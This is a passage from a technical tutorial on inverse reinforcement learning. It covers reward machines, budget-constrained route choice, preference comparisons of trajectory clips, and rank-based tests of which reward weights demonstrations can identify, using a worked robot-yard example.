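A reward machine is a general way to write down such a memory. *FORM* (2025), a paper on learning these machines, describes them as finite-state machines that represent reward functions and use their state as external memory. The machine has a few nodes, and each state of the environment has a label. The current node and the new label determine the next node and the reward. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the example of a robot patrolling four rooms, A to D, on a grid of 16 cells. The machine moves to its next node when the robot reaches the next room in the order, so four nodes are enough. Backward recursion then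 runs on 16 × 4 = 64 combinations of cell and node.

#### Learning the machine from behaviour

A designer who does not know what the demonstrator remembers can look for it in the demonstrations. If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues has three stages:

1. It lists every pair of label histories after which the demonstrator's action probabilities differ in some state.
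2. It searches for the smallest machine that sends the two histories of each pair to different nodes. A solver for logical constraints does the search.
3. It fits rewards to the combinations of state and node by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

They proved that histories of up to |S|u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. In the proof, the true machine and the learned one run side by side. There are at most |S|u² combinations of a state and two nodes, so any longer history visits some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. The learned machine therefore reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour after histories of any length, although it may differ from the true machine in ways that do not show in behaviour.

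For the patrol, the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough. The search found six machines, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. With a hallway added between the rooms, the search used histories of nine steps, because the robot took longer to reach each node. Assuming that the machine never changes node while the robot stays in a room also helped, reducing the number of history pairs in the first patrol from 168,341 to 7,264.

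In another example, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second, without passing through a forbidden one. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step. Passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, the robot's later choices did not affect its reward, so it acted at random, and its later behaviour did not show whether it had succeeded. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the behaviour. When limited to three nodes, the algorithm found a machine that was smaller than the true one and fitted equally well.

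This method needs labels for the states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, removed that requirement by searching for the labels and the machine together, with the same limit on the length of histories. They also gave a version in which the learner requests extensions of chosen trajectories to reduce the data needed. Both papers assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after every history up to the required length. Even six steps with four labels allow up to 4,096 label sequences, and a real set of demonstrations would cover many of them rarely or not at all. The 2025 paper leaves finite sets of demonstrations to future work. According to *FORM*, learning a machine also quickly becomes infeasible as the numbers of nodes and events grow.

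### Remembering a budget

Sometimes the demonstrator has a limit on a running total, such as battery charge used or time taken. Suppose the yard robot has only enough charge for four moves, so the short route is the only one it can take. Taking it then gives no evidence about how the robot values mud, but a fit that ignores the battery will lower c without limit, as if the robot strongly preferred mud.

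*Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) adds the cost so far to the state. Once that cost exceeds the budget, the sum of exponentiated returns for finishing the trip becomes 0, so routes over budget have zero probability. The other routes keep their relative probabilities. In one example, four routes take 2, 2.5, 3 and 3 hours, and each hour adds −2 to the return. Without a budget, the model gives the routes probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With a budget of 2.5 hours, the first two have probabilities of 73% and 27%.

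Their example with charging stations shows how much an energy budget can affect the choice of route. Visiting a station resets the energy used to zero. The longest of four routes has a probability of 3% when a full battery holds five units, but it is the only feasible route when the battery holds three, because it passes both stations. An observer who didn't know about the battery would wrongly infer that the driver likes long trips.

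The budget also prevents the infinite sums over loops described in the previous section. If every move uses some of the budget, the robot can never return to the same place with the same amount left, so the extended network has no loops and the recursion has exactly one solution for any weights. On the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 24 nodes and 76 links, the usual method failed in every set-up while the constrained one always worked. This comparison favoured the constrained model because Tran and his co-authors generated the trips from it, with positive weights on some links.

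They also simulated electric vehicles on networks of 20 to 50 nodes, where the constrained model improved the average log-likelihood by 10% to 21%, again on trips it had generated itself.

The real data were 1,832 trips in Borlänge. The budget was 106 links, the length of the longest trip.

| | Usual model | With the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on travel time | −2.49 | −2.51 |
| Average log-likelihood, all trips | −3.44 | −3.39 |
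| Average log-likelihood, held-out trips | −3.43 | −3.38 |

The gain is small, and it is weak evidence about whether drivers have such a limit. Tran and colleagues prove that ruling out routes nobody took can only raise the probabilities of the routes people took. If they kept the limit at 106 for the held-out trips, they had set it partly from those same trips. The computation took about 50 times as long as for the usual model, though still under ten hours. Tran and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because traffic was light and travellers were not short of time.

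### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that there is an environment and a task that no such reward can express.

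Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. To see the problem, imagine a robot that passes through two rooms and switches on a red or a green lamp in each. The owner wants the colours to differ. If the reward depends only on the room and the lamp, the value V of a policy is one number for the first room plus another for the second. It follows that

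V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green).

If the two policies on the left are the best, the two on the right must be equally good. Even if the acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value, they cannot both be better than both of the others.

Suppose half the demonstrations pass a red lamp in the first room and a green lamp in the second, and the other half pass them in the opposite order. Each color appears half the time in each room, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reproduces those averages by treating the rooms as independent. It predicts each of the four combinations 25% of the time, so half of its predicted trips are red-red or green-green, which nobody demonstrated.

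Remembering the first lamp solves this problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express this ranking of policies, and so can temporal logic formulas, which describe how events should follow one another.

Abel and colleagues also give the example of an instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid. A reward for this task must make all four directions optimal in each cell, which makes any mixture of them optimal too. In another of their tasks, two policies differ only in a state that the robot never reaches. Neither a reward nor a demonstration can separate those policies, so this case matters less to an observer. Bowling and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of counterexample.

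Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient test of whether a particular task has a suitable reward. The test computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses a linear program to look for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others. A designer can adapt the test to a list of features by using expected feature counts instead of visits. Passing the test in one environment doesn't show that the same weights will work in several, because Abel and colleagues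 proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment without any single reward working in all of them.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Discounting can make a task non-additive even when each of its parts is additive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

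| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice, and if they evaluate it afresh, they play again. If they do this every day, they end up following the worst plan in the table. An observer who fitted one ordinary reward to this behaviour would conclude that the person prefers always playing to always working, although the person values always playing only a third as much.

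Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the objectives can have different discount rates, no combined preferences that don't depend on the past can meet all three of these requirements: they satisfy the usual axioms for gambles, a plan that is better today is still better tomorrow, and two options rank equally whenever they are equally good on every separate objective.

The solution is to store a current weight for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at each step. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person keeps to the plan.

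For inverse reinforcement learning, this means discounting each feature at its own rate before summing it. The return is still linear in the feature weights. If the rates are fixed, the step number determines all the remembered weights, so a recursion that already tracks the step number needs no further memory. The method assumes that the demonstrator sticks to the original plan. Pitis doubts that they always should, since the first day's preferences would then govern all later days, and he proposes a compromise in which the influence of those early preferences gradually fades.

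### Learning from comparisons of trajectories

So far, the observer has learned from demonstrations, and the model has had to compare each one with every other feasible trajectory. An observer can avoid that by showing a person two trajectories, A and B, and asking which is better. A common model of the answer is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·[f(A) − f(B)])).

The formula uses only the features of these two trajectories, so f can include anything the designer can compute from a complete recording, such as the steepest climb, the average noise or the number of different rooms photographed. Suppose a person chooses the gentler route 80% of the time when the steepest slopes differ by five percentage points and everything else is equal. The fitted penalty is then log(4)/5, or about 0.28 per percentage point, and calculating it requires no recursion.

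The recursion problem returns when the robot has to act on the weights, because it must search all the routes for the best one. The designer can either add the steepest slope so far to the state, or generate perhaps 1,000 candidate routes and score each one. The second method works with any feature, but the candidates may leave out a good route.

#### Does the end of a clip count?

People usually compare short clips, and the standard model scores each clip by summing the rewards within it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that people also consider where a clip ends. In the paper's example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly and each step has a reward of −1. One clip has a single step and ends at the edge of the grid, while the other has two steps and ends closer to the treasure. The summed rewards are −1 and −2, yet many people would sensibly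 prefer the second clip.

In the yard, this can mislead a fit when each clip covers only the first three moves of a route. The muddy clip has a summed reward of −3 − 2c and ends right next to the goal. The dry clip has a summed reward of −3 but leaves two dry cells to cross, worth −2. A person with c = 0.5 who considers the rest of the trip compares −4 with −5 and prefers the muddy clip. A model that uses only the rewards within the clips can fit this choice only with a negative c, which would wrongly imply that the person likes mud.

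Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways to score a clip:

| Score | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) | The person ignores what comes next |
| Cumulative advantage | Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)], with optimal values | The person's beliefs about the environment are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | The person has some estimate V of what comes next, right or wrong |

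The second score adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. It goes wrong if, for example, the person mistakenly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. They will approve of steps to the left, and a learner that knows the true map will infer a large reward at the left edge. The third score can attribute that approval to V rather than to the reward.

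This separation provably works under two assumptions. Some reward must represent the person's preferences between complete futures, and the person must compare clips by imagining how each would continue. Then, for any r and V that reproduce all the choices, r ranks complete futures as the person does, so the robot can plan with r alone. Fitting the third score still recovers a suitable reward if people in fact use only the partial return, but fitting the partial return is not guaranteed to do so if people use the third score.

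V is a trajectory feature because it depends only on the clip's last state. In a small world, the designer can fit V with one indicator per final cell. The first assumption still requires an additive reward, so the theorem doesn't cover someone who cares about the steepest climb unless the state includes the steepest slope so far.

The evidence about what people actually do is indirect. Marklund and Van Roy cite a 2017 study by Christiano and others, in which rewards fitted with the partial return anticipated later rewards, as one would expect if people had taken the ends of the clips into account.

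## Checking which rewards the features can identify

Most of the fits for the yard so far have fixed the step weight at −1 and estimated only the mud penalty c. If the designer leaves both weights free, the same trips no longer determine either one, however many there are. The designer can check this before collecting any demonstrations, because it depends only on the features and the routes the robot could take.

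### Differences between counts

In the maximum-entropy model of a deterministic environment, dividing one trajectory's probability by another's cancels Z:

log [P(τ) / P(τ′)] = w·[f(τ) − f(τ′)].

Unlimited demonstrations determine the right-hand side for every pair of trajectories, but nothing more about w. In the yard, the long route's feature counts minus the short route's are (2, −2). If the robot takes the long route on 80% of trips, the odds are 4 to 1, so 2w₁ − 2w₂ = log 4, where w₁ is the step weight and w₂ is the mud weight. This gives w₁ − w₂ ≈ 0.69, and every pair of weights with that difference fits the demonstrations equally well.

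| Step weight | Mud weight | Long trips in the yard | Longer trips in a dry yard with routes of 3 and 5 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.69 | 80% | 2% |
| −1 | −1.69 | 80% | 12% |
| 0 | −0.69 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.69 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the robot doesn't mind mud at all and takes the long route because it likes moving.

Adding the middle route, with counts (4, 1), does not help, because it differs from the short route by (1, −1), which is half of the difference the observer already knows. The number of steps plus the number of muddy cells is 5 on all three routes, so adding the same amount to both weights changes all three returns equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

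A route through seven dry cells does help, because its counts, (7, 0), differ from those of the long route by (2, 0). If the robot takes this route one eighth as often as the long route, then 2w₁ = −log 8, and the weights are −1.04 for a step and −1.73 for mud.

The same check works for any list of features. We subtract the counts of one reference trajectory from those of other trajectories and write the differences as the rows of a matrix D. The rank of D is the largest number of independent rows, meaning rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. Demonstrations determine all the weights if the rank equals the number of features. With the short route as the reference, the long and middle routes give the rows (2, −2) and (1, −1), which have rank 1. The seven-cell route adds the row (4, −2), which raises the rank to 2.

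If the rank of D is less than the number of features, some nonzero vector v satisfies Dv = 0, and the designer can add any multiple of v to the weights without changing any prediction. In the yard with three routes, v is (1, 1). The designer doesn't need to list every trajectory. Extra rows can't lower the rank, so a sample is enough if its rank equals the number of features.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) developed this test for rewards with a separate value for every state-action pair. In a deterministic environment with one starting state, maximum-entropy demonstrations always determine the returns of trajectories up to a shared constant, which is enough to compare trajectories. Whether they also determine the reward of each step depends on the rank of a matrix that counts how often each trajectory visits each state-action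 pair.

Their counterexample shows that this can fail when outcomes are random. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, the agent chooses its actions uniformly too, even if one state is worth 10 more than the others. Its behaviour therefore doesn't reveal that the trajectories have different returns.

### What an optimal demonstrator leaves open

If an optimal robot takes the long route, we can infer only that 2w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a boundary through zero, including the boundary. If the seven-cell route is also available and the robot never takes it, then w₁ ≤ 0 as well. The remaining weights form a wedge with its point at zero.

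More routes can narrow the wedge, but it will always include zero weights, because they satisfy every inequality of this kind. The feature differences here have rank 2, which would be enough to identify the weights in the maximum-entropy model, but an optimal demonstrator's choices reveal only the sign of w·[f(τ) − f(τ′)], not its size.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The fixed total rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but it still allows one that is the same for every pair. In a task that never ends, such a reward makes all behaviour optimal.

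They also show how imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of rewards further. For each demonstrator, the designer declares the most return it could be losing compared with the best behaviour. Suppose the step weight is −1 again and an optimal robot takes the long route, so c is at least 1 but has no upper limit. A second robot with the same reward takes the short route, and the designer knows that it loses at most 0.5 of return by doing so. The loss is 2c − 2, so c is at most 1.25.

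This reasoning requires the declared limit to be correct. If the second robot was actually losing 1, the designer has excluded the true c, which is 1.5. When the declared limits are correct, each new demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action pairs seen so far and α is the (discounted) share of time that the new demonstrator spends outside them. With 20 pairs seen and 30% of the time spent elsewhere, this guarantee requires a limit below 0.015. That is less strict than it looks, since rewards that add up to 1 are each small.

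### Features that cancel

If a feature's count is the same on every trajectory, its column in D is all zeros, and its weight can take any value without changing any prediction. Three kinds of feature have constant counts in ways that are easy to overlook.

A **constant feature**, equal to 1 at every step, has the same total on every trajectory when all episodes are equally long, so its weight can't be identified. The weight of the yard's step feature can be identified because the routes have different lengths. This would no longer be true if every recording continued to step 100 with the robot parked at the goal and the feature still equal to 1. Setting the feature to 0 at the goal fixes this.

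**Progress.** A designer may want to reward the robot for getting closer to the goal. In general, let Ψ(s) be any number attached to a state, called its potential, and let the feature for a move from s to s′ be γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s). Over a trajectory with T moves, the discounted count is

[γΨ(s₁) − Ψ(s₀)] + γ[γΨ(s₂) − Ψ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΨ(s_T) − Ψ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials at the two ends remain. If all trips start in the same cell and the potential at the goal is 0, the count is the same for all of them. For example, if Ψ is minus the number of columns between the robot and the goal, and the start is four columns away, the count is 0 − (−4) = 4 on both routes.

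Adding such a term to a reward is potential shaping, the remedy for the bicycle that went in circles. It leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so it can safely speed up learning, but for the same reason no demonstration can show whether the demonstrator's own reward includes such a term. In the original yard, the sum of the step and mud features is a potential-shaping feature, because from any cell the remaining steps and muddy cells add up to the same number whichever way the robot finishes.

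If episodes can end in states with different potentials, the term γᵀΨ(s_T) no longer cancels, and a progress feature works like an indicator for the kind of ending. Leaving the discount out of the feature can also make its sum differ between routes. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum of plain column changes is 3.44 on the short route and 3.10 on the long one, because the long route makes its progress one move later.

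**Cell colour.** If the yard is coloured like a chessboard, with the start and the goal black, a feature can be 1 when the robot enters a white cell. A robot that must move at every step alternates between the colours, so the count is the same in all episodes of equal length. The yard's routes differ in length, and the robot enters two white cells on the short route, which has three steps, and three on the long route, which has five. But on any trip of n steps, even with detours, it enters (n + 1)/2 white cells. Demonstrations can therefore determine w₁ plus half the weight on white cells, but not the two weights separately.

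The problem is that every loop in the yard has an even length. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues call an environment periodic if some whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that a periodic environment always leaves part of an unrestricted reward undetermined. At γ = 0.9, for example, the observer can add 1 to the reward of every black cell and subtract 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 from the reward of every white one. Each loss is discounted by one more step than the gain before it, so the two cancel exactly in an endless task.

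Cao and colleagues also give a small environment with loops of lengths 2 and 3. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Here are the undiscounted visit counts for three trajectories of seven states.

| Trajectory | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

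Subtracting the first row from the others gives (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −2). These differences are independent, so they determine the three state rewards up to a shared constant. If C led to A instead, both loops would have length 2 and every such trajectory would visit A exactly four times, so we couldn't learn from any demonstration how the reward of A compares with the other two.

Letting the robot wait in a cell creates a loop of length 1, which breaks the chessboard pattern. Cao and colleagues consider the case where outcomes are certain, episodes have a fixed length and the observer knows the final reward. They prove that if the agent can wait at the start and reach every state from there within d moves, demonstrations of d + 1 moves determine the reward of every action in every state, up to one constant. In the yard, the farthest cell is five moves from the start, so demonstrations of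 six moves are enough. Short fixed episodes are informative because the robot's behaviour changes as the end approaches. On the last move, only the immediate reward and the known final reward matter.

### One free value for every state

Endless tasks have no last move to help the observer. Random outcomes also require a different test, based on the causal version of the model. Taking the logarithm of its action probabilities, π(a|s), and writing out Q gives

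R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer can measure the policy π but not the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, any choice of V gives exactly one reward that produces the observed behaviour. Observing one demonstrator in one environment therefore leaves V free to take any value at each state.

Counting unknowns gives the same number. With the two direct routes, the yard has nine cells before the goal and ten moves, each of which could have its own reward. The robot has a choice only at the start, so the observer learns one proportion. That leaves nine unknowns, one per cell.

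The observer can't tell whether a move is rewarding in itself or leads somewhere good. The free part of the reward, V(s) − γE[V(s′)], is a potential-shaping term with its sign reversed, averaged over the next state. So under the maximum-entropy model, the rewards that fit are exactly those equal to the true reward plus a shaping term.

Features reduce this freedom by excluding most shaping terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test for a single environment. It uses two tables with one row per state-action pair:

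- Φ has one column per feature and contains the feature values.
- U has one column per state. Each entry is 1 if the pair starts in that state and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability that the pair leads to that state. The weighted sums of these columns are all the possible shaping terms.

If the rank of the tables Φ and U placed side by side equals the sum of their separate ranks, the features can express no shaping term other than zero. Demonstrations then determine the reward exactly. They also determine the weights if no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

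The original yard fails the check. Its goal ends the episode and needs no column, so U has rank 9. Φ has rank 2, so together they would need rank 11, but there are only ten rows. In general, a problem with |S| states and |A| actions in each state can pass with at most |S|(|A| − 1) features. For a grid of 36 cells with four actions, the limit is 108, so one indicator per state-action pair, or 144 features, cannot pass.

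One indicator per cell does better, although it can't determine the constant shared by all the rewards. Cao and colleagues give a condition that needs no matrix when rewards depend only on the state and each action has a certain outcome. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one move from the same state. If the links connect all the states into one group, demonstrations determine every state's reward up to a shared constant. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, a robot that can't wait always moves to a cell of the opposite colour, so the links form two groups and the condition fails. If the robot can wait, each cell is linked to its neighbours and the condition holds.

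#### When the demonstrator has a limit

Restrictions on the demonstrator can also make the reward ambiguous. In an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, but a safety rule allows the better one at most 75% of the time. The agent would choose it 88% of the time without the rule, so it chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a reward difference of log 3, about 1.10, instead of 2. Even an observer who knows about the rule learns only that the difference is at least 1.10. The rank test still works if the designer adds the quantities that the safety rule limits as extra columns of U.

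### Using a second environment or discount factor

Shaping terms depend on the discount factor and on where actions lead. A term that leaves one demonstrator's behaviour unchanged will usually change the behaviour of another who has the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough.

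In the yard, each demonstrator identifies only one number. The robot with γ = 1 gave w₁ − w₂ ≈ 0.69. A second robot with the same weights and γ = 0.9 compares discounted counts, and the difference between its routes is (1.39, −1.71). This isn't a multiple of the first robot's difference, (2, −2), so the two proportions together determine both weights.

| Step weight | Mud weight | Long trips at γ = 1 | Long trips at γ = 0.9 |
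|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.69 | 80% | 82% |
| 0 | −0.69 | 80% | 77% |
| 0.69 | 0 | 80% | 72% |

However, the proportions in the last column are close together. Even if the observer knew the 80% exactly, they would need roughly 200 trips by the second robot to separate 82% from 77% by two standard errors. The observer can predict this difficulty from the singular values of the difference matrix, which measure how strongly the returns respond to changes of the weights in different directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is about 20 here. It is 2.6 with one robot at γ = 1 and the seven-cell dry route added, using the long route as the reference. A new route would therefore be much more useful than a second discount factor.

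Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the condition that environments be "sufficiently different" with a rank that a designer can compute. For two environments, they put the two tables of shaping terms side by side and take the rank of the combined table. This rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour in the endless tasks they study. If the rank equals 2|S| − 1, demonstrations from both environments determine any reward up to a constant.

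In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the highest possible. It was also high enough on a grid of 100 cells with γ = 0.9, where one demonstrator moved randomly 40% of the time and the other 20%. Changing only the discount factor also worked on this grid. The recovered rewards then matched the true ones up to a constant shift.

Designers often have to estimate transition probabilities from data, and noise can give the estimated table full rank even when the true table lacks it. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error of each estimated transition matrix. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

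#### Variables the agent can't influence

Demonstrations can't identify some rewards, no matter how many environments they come from. Suppose the state includes the weather, which actions don't affect, and a feature is 1 whenever it rains. In an endless task, every policy has the same expected discounted number of rainy steps, so the weight on rain can't affect any choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains a variable that changes independently of the actions and of everything else, demonstrations can't determine an unrestricted reward even up to a constant. This holds for any number of demonstrators, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

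The weight on rain in the yard would not cancel completely, because longer trips include more rainy steps, but it would be hard to separate from the step weight. As with the season, an interaction feature such as "entering mud in the rain" avoids the problem if the robot can see the weather.

A simulated firm illustrates both the problem and a solution. Its state consists of its capital and its current productivity, each with 20 possible levels, for a total of 400 states. The firm chooses how much to invest, but productivity rises and falls on its own. Rolland and colleagues used two environments, and productivity was more volatile in one than in the other. The rank was 552, but determining an unrestricted reward would have required a rank of 799.

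They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. To identify the weights, the combined matrix needs a rank of 2|S| plus the number of features if the features can't express a constant reward, or one less if they can. The rank was 803 = 2·400 + 3, so the two firms' behaviour determined all three weights exactly. No weighted sum of these features depends on productivity alone, so the restriction removed the ambiguity that remained with an unrestricted reward.

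### Fewer features, stronger assumptions

The three features worked because the simulated firm's reward was a weighted sum of them, with weights 1, 1 and −1. If a real firm also paid a fixed cost whenever it changed its capital, none of the three features would record it. The rank would still be 803, since it doesn't depend on the true reward, and the fit would still produce a single set of weights, but those weights would partly reflect the missing cost.

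In the yard, a designer can pass the test by dropping the step feature, which sets its weight to 0. The 80% split then determines a single mud weight, −0.69. If the true weights are −1 for steps and −1.69 for mud, this model matches the robot's behavior in the original yard but predicts that the robot will take the longer of two dry routes half the time, when it actually does so on 12% of trips. Holding the step weight at −1 is the same kind of assumption, and the fitted c is right only if the true step weight is −1.

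Adding features makes it more likely that some weights can express the true reward, but it also allows more shaping terms that can't be distinguished from that reward using the data. The better way to remove the ambiguity is to collect different evidence, such as trips in a yard with a longer dry route. If this isn't possible, the designer has to either make an assumption that might be wrong or report a range of weights. The advantage of a range is that its width shows how much uncertainty remains after the demonstrations, which dropping a feature would hide.

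### When partial identification is enough

How much of this matters depends on how the designer will use the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can imitate a demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's true preferences, but needs to identify those preferences in order to understand them.

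For imitation in the same environment, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whether or not the weights are unique. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed doesn't involve the rank test. The bound is about 15,300 demonstrations for 3 features and 21,700 for 22 if features lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and the designer wants a 95% chance of losing at most 0.1 per step (as a discounted average).

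Predicting behaviour in a new environment is harder, and it is often why people infer a reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and others estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under very high taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of lower taxes. Danish taxes had hardly varied, so there was little direct evidence of how people would respond to a cut.

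#### A test for one particular new yard

In the maximum-entropy model, the designer can check whether the difference in counts between the new routes is a weighted sum of the rows of D. If it is, all weights that fit the old yard make the same prediction. For example, routes with counts (4, 3) and (7, 0) differ by (3, −3), which is 1.5 times the known difference, so the odds of taking the dry route are 4 to the power of 1.5, or 8 to 1, whatever the step weight is.

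Dry routes of three and five cells differ by (2, 0), which is not a multiple of (2, −2), so the prediction can be anything between 0% and 100%. The same applies to the earlier prediction of 29% dry trips for a yard with one muddy cell and a dry detour of three extra steps. With a step weight of 0 instead of −1, the prediction from the same data would have been 75%.

Rolland and colleagues prove a similar result for random environments. Demonstrations in two environments are enough to find optimal behaviour in a third if adding demonstrations from the third would not reduce the ambiguity further. They confirm this for the firm without using features. The rank of 552 left the reward far from determined, but any reward that fitted the demonstrations at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 also gave optimal behaviour at 0.6.

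The same happened on a grid with 400 states. Each state combined a cell with a wind direction, and the wind pushed the agent one extra cell. Adding demonstrators reduced the ambiguity until there were four, and further ones made no difference. The reward was still not unique, but the remaining ambiguity did not stop it from producing optimal behaviour under other wind distributions.

#### Transfer to many environments

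A designer who doesn't know the new environment in advance needs demonstrations that determine much more about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for a reward to work under all small changes in the transition probabilities and under any safety limits, demonstrations must determine it up to a constant. The results for the wind and the firm are consistent with this because they involved specific changes under which the ambiguity happened to be harmless.

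The danger comes from storing a shaping term as a reward for each state and action. Suppose the fit gives a bonus of 1 for the action "go right" in every cell, along with the true penalties for steps and mud. In an undiscounted yard where moves always succeed, this bonus rewards progress towards the goal and is harmless as long as "go left" has a penalty of 1. But if somebody closes a gate on the lower row, a robot that tries to go right through it stays where it is and still collects the bonus. If the bonus is larger than the step penalty, the robot will keep pushing against the gate forever. Computing the bonus from the cell that the robot reaches avoids this, because a failed move then earns no bonus.

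#### Deciding with a range of rewards

For an optimal demonstrator, the designer can check whether all the remaining weights make the same behavior best. Earlier, the behavior of an optimal robot and of one with a known limit on its losses narrowed c to between 1 and 1.25. In a new yard where avoiding one muddy cell takes three extra steps, every c in that range makes the muddy route better, so the designer can choose that route without knowing the exact value.

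If avoiding five muddy cells takes six extra steps, the dry route is better only when c is above 1.2, so the better route isn't the same for all the values of c. Taking the muddy route loses at most 0.25, at c = 1.25, while taking the dry route could lose 1, at c = 1. The muddy route is therefore safer, and the designer may decide that a possible loss of 0.25 is too small to justify collecting more demonstrations.

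For the original environment, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use a related measure, the most that the truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward still in the set. This worst loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. It can also be small without any near-optimal demonstrator if the imperfect ones cover enough different behaviour to exclude the bad rewards.

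A worst loss of zero shows that the right behaviour is optimal under every remaining reward, but a planner may still not find it. The remaining rewards may include one that is equal everywhere, which makes every other behaviour optimal too. The designer therefore also has to choose a reward that separates good behaviour from bad.

### The check as a procedure

1. Decide how the demonstrator chooses. If it is optimal, write one inequality per alternative route and expect a range of weights. The remaining steps assume the maximum-entropy model.
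2. If outcomes are certain, compute the feature counts of a few dozen varied trajectories, including poor ones, with the demonstrator's discount factor. Subtract one trajectory's counts from the rest and compute the rank. If outcomes are random, use the tables Φ and U instead.
3. If the rank is too low, find the combination of features that cancels. In the yard it is step plus mud. Look for constants, measures of progress, properties that alternate from step to step, and variables such as the weather.
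4. If the rank is high enough, compute the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, after putting the features on comparable scales. A ratio of 20 or more suggests that some weights will need a lot of data.
5. To repair a low rank, first look for new evidence: a route, a yard or a demonstrator with a different discount factor that adds an independent row. If there is none, fix a weight from outside knowledge or drop a feature, and record this as an assumption.
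6. For each new yard, check whether the differences between its routes are weighted sums of the old rows. If they aren't, move the weights along the direction that the demonstrations left free, as far as seems plausible, and report the whole range of predictions.

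## Selecting and learning features from data

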